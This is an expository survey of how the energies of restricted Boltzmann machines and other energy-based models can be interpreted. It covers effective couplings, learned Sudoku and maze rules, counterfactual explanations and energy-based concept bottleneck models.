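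The comparison reversed once Beentjes and Khamseh used the fact that a spin depends only on its neighbours. With 10,000 samples at T = 2.2, they could then estimate every neighbour coupling and about 83 per cent of the others, while an RBM does not train well on so little data. Knowing which spins are neighbours is a large part of the answer, but statistical tests of independence can identify them when the grid is unknown.

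In *Thermodynamics of the Ising model encoded in restricted Boltzmann machines*, Gu and Zhang (2022) trained RBMs on larger magnets, with 4,096 spins arranged in a 64×64 or 16×16×16 grid. They measured how similar the weights of two spins are and used that similarity to locate the critical temperature. The similarity is closely related to the small-weight estimate of the coupling between the spins. This is evidence that the weights carry physical information at that size, though it is a weaker test than checking each coupling individually.

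### Couplings depend on the coding

The Ising model is an easy test because all of its interactions are pairwise. If a model also has higher-order interactions, the coupling between two variables depends on the states of the other variables, and the choice between 0/1 and ±1 coding determines which of its values one reports.

The exclusive-or formula (x ⊕ y) ↔ z from the previous section illustrates this. In 0/1 coding, its Penalty Logic energy has seven terms, including −2xy and 4xyz. If we recode the variables as spins s₁ = 2x − 1, s₂ = 2y − 1 and s₃ = 2z − 1, the same energy becomes (1 + s₁s₂s₃)/2, which has only a constant and a three-way term. So x and y attract each other with strength 2 in the first coding and have no pairwise coupling in the second. Both descriptions are correct, because x and y attract with strength 2 when z is off and repel with strength 2 when z is on. The 0/1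 coefficient gives the interaction when z is off, and the ±1 coefficient averages the two cases.

In general, a pairwise coupling in 0/1 coding describes how two variables interact when all the others are off. In ±1 coding, it describes their interaction averaged over every setting of the others (divided by 4, because a spin changes by 2 where a 0/1 variable changes by 1). For images of handwritten digits, the 0/1 coupling describes two white pixels on an otherwise black background, and the ±1 coupling describes two pixels in random noise. Neither background looks like a digit, so both couplings describe the model on images for which it had little or no training data.

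The ±1 version is also harder to compute, since with 64 spins the average for one pair runs over 2⁶² settings. *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues, 2024) maps an RBM directly onto an Ising model with interactions of all orders. Seoane, one of the researchers, explains in lecture slides how they approximate this average. The other spins affect a hidden unit only through their summed input. By the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately Gaussian when there are many visible units, which makes the average easy to compute. The approximation should be worst when a few large weights dominate the sum. As controlled tests, Seoane lists data from a one-dimensional Ising chain and from a chain with added three-spin interactions. The second test is more important, because a method can pass the first while confusing two-spin and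 three-spin effects.

The approximation is avoidable for very small machines. *A statistical approach to topological entanglement* (2023) gives a closed formula for interactions of any order and uses it to track how the couplings of RBMs with three and four spins change during training.

Leaving out higher-order interactions introduces a separate error. In an example from Beentjes and Khamseh, two variables have a pairwise coupling J₁₂ and a three-way coupling J₁₂₃ with a third. A model with only pairwise terms estimates the pairwise coupling as J₁₂ plus J₁₂₃ times the average of the third variable, so it can find a coupling where none exists or miss a real one. On complete exclusive-or data, every pair of variables is statistically independent, so a pairwise model would find no interactions. An RBM avoids this error because it can represent the three-way term.

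### Handwritten digits

How much higher-order interactions matter depends on the data. Bulso and Roudi trained RBMs with 50 to 1,200 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, after reducing each image's 784 pixels to black or white. They compared the standard RBM with three variants whose hidden units respond linearly, exponentially, or linearly above a threshold.

The interactions became weaker with each order, as the small-weight rule predicts. In almost every case Bulso and Roudi examined, a typical three-pixel term was about a thirtieth of a typical two-pixel term. They conclude that these machines are essentially low-order models. However, they measured strengths only up to third order, and the combined effect of the terms also depends on how many there are. A picture with 100 white pixels contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The triples would together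 have about a fifth of the effect of the pairs if their signs were random, but could match it if their signs mostly agreed.

How well the machines fit the data is better evidence for the conclusion. The linear variant can represent only single and pairwise terms, yet it had the highest likelihood of the four variants up to about 400 hidden units, even though it stopped improving after about 100. The exponential variant overtook it only with more than 400. Pairs of pixels evidently account for much of what the machines learn about digits, and higher-order terms help when a machine has enough hidden units to represent them.

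The estimates also become less reliable at higher orders. If each weight has a relative error of 10 per cent, the error is about 21 per cent for a pairwise term, 33 per cent for a three-way term and 95 per cent for a seventh-order term. Bulso and Roudi consider terms beyond seventh order meaningless. The three-pixel terms differed between the nonlinear variants. The pairwise terms mostly matched, but only after rescaling, because nonlinear machines with more hidden units had stronger couplings. The value of a coupling between two pixels therefore depends partly on the size of the machine, while the relative strengths of the couplings are more stable.

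### Protein sequences

Proteins offer a test on natural data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and related species have slightly different versions of the same chain. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often favors a matching mutation at the other, so the two vary together across species. Two positions that don't touch can also vary together because both are linked to a third, as in the row of three spins.

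Direct coupling analysis is the usual way to separate the two cases. It aligns thousands of related sequences and fits a Potts model, which is an Ising model whose variables have more than two values, here the 20 amino acids and a gap. The pairs of positions with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts, and researchers count how many of them touch in a structure measured in the laboratory. Each pair has a table of 21 × 21 numbers instead of a single coupling, so a protein with 100 positions has about 2.2 million coupling numbers. The reference-state problem also applies here. Researchers can shift amounts between these tables and the single-position terms without changing any energy, so they have to fix a convention before they compare strengths.

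Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson applied RBMs to this problem in a paper in eLife. According to a referee's report on eLife's *Peer review process* page, their machines capture effective pairwise couplings, as Potts models do, along with higher-order patterns from shared ancestry and the protein's function. Sequences from related species resemble each other partly because they share an ancestor, and the referees ask how this bias affects the model's ability to generalise. A coupling could therefore be read correctly from the machine and reflect a real pattern in the data without indicating which amino acids touch.

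Another approach is to give pairwise and higher-order interactions separate terms in the model. *Energy-Based Models Capture Pairwise and Higher-Order Interactions in Protein Sequence Data*, a conference abstract from the American Physical Society, describes a model with a pairwise term, as in direct coupling analysis, and an RBM term for groups of positions that vary together, which biologists call sectors. The model learned both kinds of interaction from artificial sequences generated by a model with known interactions. Like the Ising experiments, this shows that the method can work when the true interactions are known, but natural sequences are also complicated by shared ancestry. Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane (2025), in *Inferring Higher-Order Couplings with Neural Networks*, also go beyond the pairwise models that have dominated this field.

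Comparing couplings with contacts is a looser check than comparing them with the known couplings of a magnet. It tests only whether the strongest couplings belong to the right pairs, so an RBM whose couplings were all twice as large as they should be would get the same score. Positions may also interact without touching, in which case a correct coupling counts as a false prediction. And a contact map can't be used to test three-way terms, which are where an RBM is supposed to improve on a Potts model.

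### From a list to an explanation

A model with N binary variables has 2^N − 1 possible interactions. For the 8×8 magnet that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so every analysis computes them only up to some order. Any single low-order coefficient takes little computation.

Even the list of pairwise couplings can be unwieldy. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation as translating what a model has learned into a language humans can understand. The magnet's 2,016 pairwise couplings are easy to interpret in this sense, because they reduce to the statement that neighbours attract with strength 1/T and other pairs do not interact. For digits there are 306,936 pairwise couplings, nearly four times the number of weights in an RBM with 100 hidden units. Computing them makes the description longer, and no one has a short statement that replaces it.

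For the magnet and the protein, the grid and the folded structure were already known, and they make the meaning of a strong coupling obvious. A strong coupling between two distant pixels has no obvious meaning until someone looks at the digits in which both are white. The list of couplings still has narrower uses, such as finding which pairs of pixels contribute most to the energy gap between an 8 and a 3, provided that interactions of the omitted orders are small for those two pictures.

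Beentjes and Khamseh's definition applies to any energy function over binary variables, including one computed by a deep network. Four evaluations of the energy give the coupling between two variables, with the other variables held at chosen values. But a deep network has no formula like the RBM's that shows each hidden unit's contribution, and nothing in its design keeps the higher-order terms small.

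## Do models that reason by lowering energy reveal the rules they have learned?

Some puzzle-solving programs treat reasoning as a search for low energy. The program keeps the given values fixed, such as the printed digits of a Sudoku, and fills the other cells with guesses. It then changes the guesses to lower the energy until the energy passes a threshold or no single change lowers it. If only correct answers have low energy, the energy function must contain the rules of the puzzle in some form, though not always one that a person can read. In one very small model, the weights are almost literally the rules of Sudoku. Larger models solve the same puzzles about as well, but they compute the energy with deep networks, and those energies don't separate into individual rules.

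### Sudoku as a table of costs

In the 1980s John Hopfield and David Tank designed energies by hand for problems of this kind. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, made such an energy trainable and fitted it to solved puzzles. Their model is CRAM, short for Compact Reasoning Associative Memory. It has no hidden units. For a filled grid x with digit xᵢ in cell i, the energy is

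E(x) = Σᵢ Bᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where Bᵢ holds one cost for each digit in cell i, and Kᵢⱼ is a 9×9 table with one cost for each combination of digits in cells i and j. (The full formula also covers cells that are still undecided between digits, through an entropy term that vanishes once every cell holds a single digit.) This is the form of the Potts models that biologists fit to proteins. The 81 cells make 3,240 pairs, so there are 262,440 pair costs and 729 single-cell costs, and all of them start at zero.

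Maximum-likelihood training would need the partition function, so Hoover and colleagues use pseudolikelihood instead. For each cell in a solved grid, they hold every other cell at its correct digit and compare the energies of the nine possible digits, so each normalizing sum has only nine terms. Training raises the probability of the correct digit, averaged over the cells.

Suppose each pair of equal digits in the same row, column or box adds 3 to the energy. Changing a 5 to a 7 in a solved grid makes it clash with the 7 already in its row, the 7 already in its column and sometimes a third 7 in its box. Any wrong digit therefore adds at least 6 to the energy, so the correct digit has a probability of at least 1 / (1 + 8e⁻⁶), or 98 per cent. If clashes added no energy, that probability would be only one in nine, so there is a strong incentive in training to penalise clashes.

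Training also includes a penalty on the size of the costs, which sets a cost to exactly zero where the examples show no constraint. This matters for interpreting the result because, as in the protein models, one can shift amounts between the pair tables and the single-cell costs without changing any energy. The penalty favours a form with few nonzero costs.

In every training run, CRAM learned positive penalties for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and left all other pair penalties at zero. Each of the 81 cells has 20 such partners (8 in its row, 8 in its column and 4 more in its box), which gives 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairs. With nine digits there are 7,290 penalties, each encoding one rule, such as "these two cells do not both hold a 5". This is Penalty Logic with learned penalties instead of handwritten ones. The trained model has about 7,700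 nonzero parameters, and the remaining 400 or so are presumably small single-cell penalties.

To solve a new puzzle, the program runs four independent searches from random fillings. Each move picks a free cell with unusually high energy, in practice one involved in a clash, and redraws its digit at random, with low-energy digits more likely. The randomness lets a search leave a local minimum. A search stops when its energy is at most 0.001 above that of the highest-energy training solution.

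CRAM solved 99.996 per cent of 412,786 test puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. Over three training runs, 51 of about 1.24 million attempts ran out of moves, and none stopped at a wrong grid. This last result follows from the weights, because a grid with even one clash can't pass the threshold as long as a clash adds more energy than the margin. Hoover and colleagues compared CRAM with looped models, which apply the same neural layers repeatedly. The best of these solved 99.87 per cent. When looped models with a stopping rule stopped on a Sudoku or maze, their answer was wrong between 0.05 and 3.54 per cent of the time.

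The readable form alone did not guarantee success. When Hoover and colleagues trained the same energy by differentiating through all ten steps of a simulated descent, it solved only 48.8 per cent of the puzzles after about five hours of training and sometimes stopped at wrong grids. Training with pseudolikelihood took 42 milliseconds on one GPU, excluding start-up.

### What the examples had to supply

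Hoover and colleagues gave the model no information about rows, columns or boxes. But they randomly relabeled the digits of the 1,000 training grids before each update, which in effect showed the model that the digits are interchangeable. The model's pairwise form is a larger hint, because every Sudoku rule concerns two cells.

In a separate test, CRAM needed about 30 different puzzles to reach 98 per cent accuracy, against about 700 for a much larger energy-based network. But each puzzle came with 99 variants, made by relabelling digits, transposing the grid and swapping rows, columns or whole bands of boxes. Choosing swaps that keep a grid valid requires knowing a good deal about rows, columns and boxes, so the training data already reflected some knowledge of the rules. The run with 1,000 grids, which used only relabelled digits, is better evidence that the 810 pairs came from the data.

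When trained on very few puzzles, CRAM settled on many incorrect solutions, and with fewer than ten puzzles a looped model did best. Missing penalties in the energy function would explain the incorrect solutions. If CRAM has not learned that two particular cells must differ, a grid in which they are equal has the same low energy as a correct one and passes the energy threshold.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), which mostly proposes a theory of how brains represent constraints, also describes a program that obtained the rules of Sudoku from solved grids by counting, without gradients. The program treats each combination of a cell and a digit as a unit, 729 in all, and lists the pairs of units in different cells that never occur together. It then looks for groups of mutually exclusive units in which the same number of units is active in every solution. In Sudoku, that number is one.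 For example, the nine units that place a 5 in row 3 form a group. There are 9 digits and 27 rows, columns and boxes, so a correct list has 243 groups.

| Solved grids | Pairs never seen together | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 105,450 | 249 |
| 100 | 79,596 | 243 |
| 500 | 7,771 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 7,293 | 243 |
| 2,000 | 7,290 | 243 |

Most of the pairs in the early rows are missing only by chance. With 100 grids there are 72,306 chance exclusions, about ten for each real rule, but they don't affect the program because it acts only on pairs inside a group, and the groups are already correct. With 75 grids it found six false groups and solved 79.3 per cent of a sample of test puzzles. At 1,000 grids only three chance exclusions remain, but keeping them would forbid the true solution of 4 per cent of the sample.

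The final count of 7,290 equals CRAM's 810 pairs times nine digits, so two unrelated methods agree on the rules. This also means the rules were easy to get from the data without any model. CRAM's weights show that the model itself relies on these rules, which counts from the training grids could not establish.

He and Wu also tried a version in which the network lowers the costs of pairs it sees in solved grids and raises the costs of pairs in grids it generates itself. After 60 rounds, all the grids it generated were valid, but it had stored only 98.6 per cent of the prohibitions. Those were enough to prevent violations of the other hundred or so, so the generated grids no longer contained the errors that would have led the network to store the rest. A person reading its costs would therefore have found an incomplete list of rules, even though the network made no mistakes. He and Wu needed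 an extra step, which completes the groups, to recover the missing rules.

### Mazes and dead ends

CRAM's maze weights are harder to interpret, although there are only 18 of them. Each cell of a 30×30 maze is either on the path or off it. Hoover and colleagues let only cells within a 3×3 window interact and use the same weights everywhere in the maze. That leaves a 2×2 table of weights for each of four directions (opposite directions reuse them) and two weights for a single cell. Walls stay off, and the start and goal stay on.

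To see how the weights work, suppose that switching a cell on raises the energy by 1.5 and that each pair of adjacent "on" cells lowers it by 1. A cell with one "on" neighbour then raises the energy by 0.5 overall, so the search turns it off. A cell with two "on" neighbours lowers the energy by 0.5, so it stays on. If the search starts with every open cell on, it turns off the tip of each dead end, then the next cell, and so on back to the junction. In a maze with only one route between any two points, every cell off the route belongs to a dead end, so only the route remains. This is dead-end filling, a standard method for solving mazes. With its 18 learned weights, CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes of this type.

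But the solution is not the lowest-energy state. In the simplified version, a path with 100 free cells has 101 adjacent pairs and an energy of 150 − 101 = 49, while a maze with all its free cells off has an energy of 0. Changing the energy values doesn't help, because dead ends disappear only if a cell adds more energy than one neighbour removes, and then every extra cell on the path raises the total. Hoover and colleagues found that the empty maze had lower energy than the solution in every maze they used for development, which is why exact solvers that minimise energy can't find the path.

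The weights alone define the correct answers for Sudoku, but for mazes they describe a step in a procedure, so a reader also needs to know where the search starts and how it moves. Someone who read only the maze model's energy function would conclude that the best answer is to draw no path.

The method fails when a maze contains loops, because the cells of a loop all have two neighbours and none is a dead end. CRAM solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, which all contain loops. Choosing the shorter way around a loop requires the distance to the goal, which the pairwise energy cannot store. Hoover and colleagues added one latent variable for each open cell. Its value settles at the sum of its neighbours' values divided by a learned number greater than 4, with an extra input at the goal, so the values shrink with distance from the goal. Links between neighbouring cells then follow these values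 towards the goal, and the search prunes cells that are not on the linked path. This version has 29 parameters and solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs. All three runs failed on the same maze, where six dead-end cells along the border support one another through the 3×3 costs.

Being able to trace a failure to particular weights is good evidence that a model is readable. But the latent variables are readable because Hoover and colleagues designed them to encode distance, and the researchers say that learning such quantities without knowing the task in advance is an open problem. Five of the added parameters set preferences among directions. Each maze used for development has at least 512 shortest paths, and the labelling program chose one using a fixed order of directions, so these parameters capture that order rather than a rule about mazes.

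Hoover and colleagues also warn against generalising from their results. Their main puzzles belong to a class that a pairwise energy can represent exactly, and hand-set weights that repeat a single value solve every test Sudoku. High scores and readable weights on these puzzles are therefore weak evidence that either would carry over to harder reasoning tasks.

### When a deep network computes the energy

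Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, trained a network with 1.8 million parameters on Sudoku-Extreme. The network represents each cell as a list of 256 numbers instead of a digit. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes the energy from these lists and the puzzle. The program starts with random lists and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the energy, with some added noise. A separate readout then converts the lists into digits. The program solved 99.4 per cent of the puzzles in a single attempt and 99.9 per cent with five.

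The model's accuracy depends on the energy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill steps with an update that the network learned directly, single-attempt accuracy fell from 98.96 to 60.05 per cent. Attempts that end in a correct grid also reach lower energies than the others, so users can score attempts by their energy. Choosing the lowest-energy attempt is nearly as accurate as choosing with knowledge of the right answer. Stopping when the gradient is small cut the computation to about a tenth without loss of accuracy.

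These signals are fallible. Hoover and colleagues found that the run had settled at a wrong grid in 0.21 per cent of the Sudokus on which the stopping rule ended it. The rule did not work at all on the mazes with a single route, because the gradient stayed at about ten times the threshold even at correct solutions. A high energy also doesn't show which cells clash.

The total energy is a sum with one term for each cell, but each term depends on all the other cells through the transformer's attention layers, so it doesn't show that cell's own contribution to breaking a rule. The terms did once help expose a bias in the scoring, though not the rule by which the network recognises a path. On Maze-Hard, Chen and colleagues noticed that path cells had negative terms, which made long detours look better than short paths. They forced the terms to be positive, and the model then discouraged unnecessary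 detours.

The network may well have learned something equivalent to the 810 pairs. An analyst could look for them by computing effective couplings, but the couplings in the previous section compare the energies of configurations of digits or pixels, whereas this energy is computed from lists of hidden numbers. Many lists decode to the same grid, so the analyst would first have to decide which one represents it.

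*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* uses a deep network to assign an energy directly to a candidate prediction, such as the next word of a text. The paper presents this energy as a learned verifier and argues that verifying is easier than generating, just as checking a path through a maze takes much less work than finding one. This is true when the verifier already has the rules. A trained verifier first has to learn what makes a path valid, and a low energy means only that training has made answers of that kind score well. The paper also treats an energy landscape that is hard to descend, or has many local minima, as a sign of uncertainty. A user could use this to decide when to distrust an answer, but not to find out what is wrong with it.

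### Checking an answer and explaining it

Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by going through its 27 rows, columns and boxes, whether the grid came from CRAM, a language model or a lucky guess. The check depends only on the puzzle, so it doesn't show how the solver works.

A guaranteed constraint is a condition that every output of a system must satisfy. Clamping guarantees that the printed digits stay in place. CRAM's threshold guarantees that an accepted grid has no clashes if the list of costs is complete, and a person can confirm this by reading the weights. The threshold does not guarantee that the search will find such a grid. Hoover and colleagues prove that a smooth, noise-free version of their search never raises the energy, but note that this does not make the end point correct. Attaching an ordinary program that rejects invalid grids to an opaque network would also guarantee that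 accepted grids have no clashes, but it would not make the network easier to understand.

Even with CRAM, individual decisions are harder to explain. To explain why a cell contains a 5, one can list the two or three clashes that each other digit would cause. This shows that the 5 fits the rest of the grid, but the model filled in most of the rest too. A human solver would derive the 5 step by step from the printed digits, whereas CRAM reached it through a long series of random changes. A log of those changes would accurately record how CRAM reached the 5, but it would not show why the 5 follows from the printed digits.

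He and Wu's solver gives a more specific reason in one case, when a puzzle has no solution. Each of its rules has a multiplier, a weight that grows while the grid breaks that rule. When they added one contradictory digit to a puzzle, the search failed to settle and the multipliers for row 1 and the top-left box rose steadily, so a user could see that those two rules were in conflict.

The company Logical Intelligence describes Kona, its energy-based reasoning model, as auditable, a word that could refer to any of the three properties. If it means that customers can check Kona's answers, they can test this themselves on problems with known rules. If it means that certain constraints always hold, the company would have to state which ones and show how the system enforces them. Showing that Kona's decisions can be explained would require the most evidence, namely access to the terms of the energy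 and experiments in which changing a term changes the answer as predicted. Without these, that claim rests on the company's word. Hoover and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and He and Wu do not compare their models with Kona, so the results on Sudoku-Extreme are not evidence for or against it.

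## Can an energy function explain a single decision?

Explaining why a model ranks one answer above another by energy means dividing the difference in their energies among causes. In one small type of model, the difference divides exactly among the hidden units. It doesn't in a deep network, so researchers use other methods there and end up answering somewhat different questions.

### A gap that divides exactly

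A classification RBM is a restricted Boltzmann machine whose visible layer holds both an input, such as a picture, and a class label. Summing out the hidden units gives a free energy for the picture paired with each class. The log-odds of class A over class B are the difference between the two free energies:

log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = d(A) − d(B) + Σⱼ [log(1 + exp(sⱼ(A))) − log(1 + exp(sⱼ(B)))].

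Here d(A) is the bias of class A, and sⱼ(A) is the total input to hidden unit j when the label is A, which is the sum of the unit's bias, the weighted pixels and its weight to class A. The pixel biases are the same for both classes, so they cancel, leaving the difference between the class biases plus one term for each hidden unit.

Suppose a model has equal class biases and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. The input to h₁ is 2 under class A and −1 under class B, so h₁ contributes 2.127 − 0.313, or +1.81, to the log-odds of class A. The input to h₂ is 0 under A and 1 under B, so h₂ contributes 0.693 − 1.313, or −0.62. The log-odds are therefore 1.19, and the probability of class A is about 0.77.

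We can also use these numbers to predict the effect of removing a unit. Without h₁, the log-odds of A fall to −0.62 and its probability to 0.35, so the machine would choose B. Without h₂, the probability of A rises to 0.86.

The pixels add the same amount to a unit's input under both classes, so the two inputs to h₁ differ by 3 for every picture. h₁ therefore always favours A, by an amount between 0 and 3 that depends on the picture. Its weights show which pictures activate it, although a single hidden unit need not represent anything a person would recognise.

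### What gradients give for a deep network

The last layer of an ordinary deep classifier is a weighted sum, so the gap between two logits divides exactly among the units that feed into it. But this division explains little, because each of those units depends on the whole image through every earlier layer. In earlier layers, one unit's effect on the gap depends on the values of the others.

Suppose the energy gap equals 2ab, where a and b are two parts of the network's input, each either 0 or 1, and both are 1. Removing either part removes the whole gap of 2, so crediting each part with the effect of its removal hands out 4 units of credit for a gap of 2. If one starts with both parts off and switches on a and then b, a gets 0 and b gets 2. In the opposite order the credit is reversed. An even split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the network favours it. (The product term is an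 effective coupling, and it belongs to the pair.)

Gradient attribution avoids the choice by instead measuring how fast the gap would change if each input changed slightly. In *SOINTER*, a paper on explaining models with many linked outputs, Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2024) note that this takes a single backward pass through the network but can suffer from saturation. For example, when h₁ has inputs of 2 and −1, the gradient of its contribution with respect to a pixel is 0.61 times the pixel's weight. If a stronger picture raises both inputs by 8, to 10 and 7, h₁ contributes almost its full 3, but the gradient drops to 0.0009 times the weight. A gradient map would then make these pixels look irrelevant when they matter most.

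One remedy, DeepLIFT, replaces gradients with differences from a reference input, so the result depends on the reference. In the 2ab example, if only a is switched on in the reference, b gets all the credit because a has not changed.

### Changing the input until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, instead of dividing the gap. For example, the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had spent 10 per cent less each month. To find such a change, a program usually starts from the real input and adjusts it by gradient descent, minimising the loss for the desired class plus a penalty for distance from the starting point.

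Many different changes can produce the same new decision. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three existing methods to turn a 9 into a 7. A method that only minimises distance produced an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. Another, which relies on the classifier's uncertainty, produced something like an adversarial example, meaning an image altered to fool a classifier. A third searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder and produced a much more convincing 7, though it may look convincing because of the autoencoder. The network classified all three as a 7 with high probability, so we can't tell from its output which one best represents what it has learned about 7s.

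Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real data for the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the model has learned for that class. They measure implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the class. They measure unfaithfulness the same way, but with samples from the model in place of the real examples. They draw these samples with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an input towards lower energy and adds a little noise. The energy is again the negative logit, here for the target class.

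Their own method, ECCCo, adds this energy to the quantity the search minimises. It also adds a penalty from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to list every reasonable label for an input. The penalty is high when the list is long, so it steers the search away from ambiguous inputs. The resulting counterfactual should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic examples look like.

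This notion of faithfulness is narrower than an account of what produced the output. It also has a weakness for ordinary classifiers, because their training does not fully determine the energies of images. Two classifiers could give the same probabilities for every possible image and still assign low energy to different images of a 7. ECCCo would then give different "faithful" counterfactuals for two models that always make the same decisions.

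Joint energy-based models, the classifiers that Grathwohl and colleagues trained to model images as well as labels, don't have this freedom. Their training objective is

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where log p(y | x) rewards correct labels and log p(x) rewards low energy for real inputs relative to inputs that the model generates. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that a single network, with a single learned representation, serves both purposes. An image sampled from the model therefore reflects the same weights that classify. The cost is in the sampling. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original method takes about 20 Langevin steps for each training update, and researchers have tested these models almost entirely on images. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) adds that they generate worse samples than dedicated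 generative models do.

If ECCCo works as intended, a joint energy-based model should give more plausible counterfactuals than an ordinary classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) says that the earlier experiments supported this, both for joint models and for ensembles of several networks. But Pezzali's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?* (2024), which Altmeyer co-supervised, found no consistent advantage. Pezzali tested eight combinations of data set and network design, using three artificial data sets and three others on digits, house prices and credit risk. He generated the counterfactuals with ECCCo, but without the conformal penalty.

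In one experiment, Pezzali trained each combination ten times as a joint model, starting from different random weights, and measured the correlation between how well each copy modelled the data and how implausible its counterfactuals were. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, whereas they would be clearly positive if better generators gave better counterfactuals. With only ten copies per combination, none of the correlations is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

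He then trained each combination once with ordinary training and once as a joint model, and generated up to 5,000 counterfactuals from each. Among the counterfactuals that changed the decision, the joint model's were more plausible in two cases, less plausible in two, and not clearly different in four. The average distance to real examples rose from 16.5 with ordinary training to 19.2 with joint training for one of the digit networks, and fell from 4.90 to 4.72 for a credit-risk network.

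The clearest failure was on an artificial data set with a central blob of points surrounded by a ring. The distance rose from 0.33 to 1.91, and Pezzali describes the joint model's counterfactuals for the ring as extremely implausible but very faithful. They matched what the model had learned about the ring, which it had learned badly. Such counterfactuals are useful for understanding the model but would give an applicant bad advice.

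The thesis is too small to settle the question. Its margins of error come from repeating the selection of inputs, not from retraining the models, so a single unusually good or bad training run could explain any of the differences. Pezzali also had no time to tune the search penalties. Still, his results count against the assumption that joint training reliably makes counterfactuals plausible.

*Counterfactual Training* aims to train networks whose counterfactuals are plausible. During training, the program generates counterfactuals for some examples and penalises the network when the counterfactuals' energy differs from that of real examples in the target class. It also trains the network to resist half-finished counterfactuals, treating them as adversarial examples. Altmeyer and colleagues report that implausibility fell by 90 per cent in the best case. Because the method improves explanations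 by changing the model, it can't explain a classifier that a bank already uses.

### Models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "yellow breast" or "black bill", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to the prediction "Kentucky Warbler" and correct any that are wrong. But in the usual design, correcting "yellow breast" does not fix a wrong prediction for "yellow belly", even though the two usually occur together.

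Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, connect the concepts through a joint energy over the image x, the concepts c and the class y:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ₁E_concept(x, c) + λ₂E_global(c, y).

Each part is a neural network that gives low energy to combinations that fit together. The experiments set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 0.3. To classify an image, the program searches for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy. When a user corrects a concept, the program holds it at the corrected value and recomputes the probabilities of the other concepts and the class.

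Correcting one concept can change the probability of another. Suppose the class is fixed and, based on the image alone, a yellow breast has 1 more unit of energy than a breast of another colour, and a yellow belly has 0.5 more than a belly of another colour. Suppose also that the global energy adds 2 if only one of them is yellow. The total energy is then lowest when neither is yellow, and the probability of a yellow belly is about 23 per cent. If a user says that the breast is yellow, a yellow belly gives a total energy of 1.5 and a belly of another colour gives 3, so the probability of a yellow belly rises to about 82 per cent.

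Xu and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by learned vectors instead of a score. They used CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts.

| Model | Single concepts correct (%) | All 112 concepts correct (%) | Class correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 96.4 | 36.4 | 75.9 |
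| Concept embedding | 96.5 | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| Energy-based | 97.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The models differ most in how often they predict every concept correctly. The energy-based model makes about three concept errors per image on average, against about four for the embedding model, but its errors are concentrated in 29 per cent of the images. An image with any error therefore has ten or eleven wrong concepts on average, against six or seven for the embedding model. We would expect this pattern if the energy-based model predicts a species first and then fits the concepts to it, in which case the concepts would follow from the decision instead of explaining it.

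The design allows this, because E_class connects the image to the class without going through the concepts. The correction experiments also support this. When users supply correct concepts, the energy-based model predicts the remaining concepts better than the two rival models, but predicts the class less accurately than either. Xu and colleagues explain that the rivals have strict bottlenecks, so even a few correct concepts greatly improve their class predictions. They add that class accuracy is not their main aim.

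The energies also give an estimate of how likely a concept is for a given species, and for the black-and-white warbler the average error is below 0.01. That error is measured against the labels in the data, so it shows that the model has learned which concepts go with which birds, but not that it used them to classify a particular photograph.

Even a strict bottleneck can be less informative than it looks. If the model passes on scores instead of yes-or-no answers, a "yellow breast" score of 0.93 can lead to a different class from a score of 0.88, and the model can learn to use these small differences to encode other information, such as the background. Researchers call this concept leakage. A user who reads "yellow breast: yes" would not see what decided the class. Xu and colleagues say that their model can mitigate leakage, but its direct connection from image to class lets the same information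 bypass the concepts.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reply in *EQ-CBM* by replacing the scores with fixed vectors. Their model stores two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and updates them during training as running averages. An energy function measures how well the image fits each, and the model passes the lower-energy vector to a simple linear classifier. In principle, the classifier then receives only one yes-or-no answer per concept.

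Fixed vectors stop information from leaking through small differences in scores, but the wrong part of an image, such as the bird's habitat, could still activate a concept. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the photographs' backgrounds with black or with unrelated scenes. EQ-CBM was the most accurate of the models they compared, and they conclude that backgrounds influence Xu and colleagues' model more than the birds' own features do.

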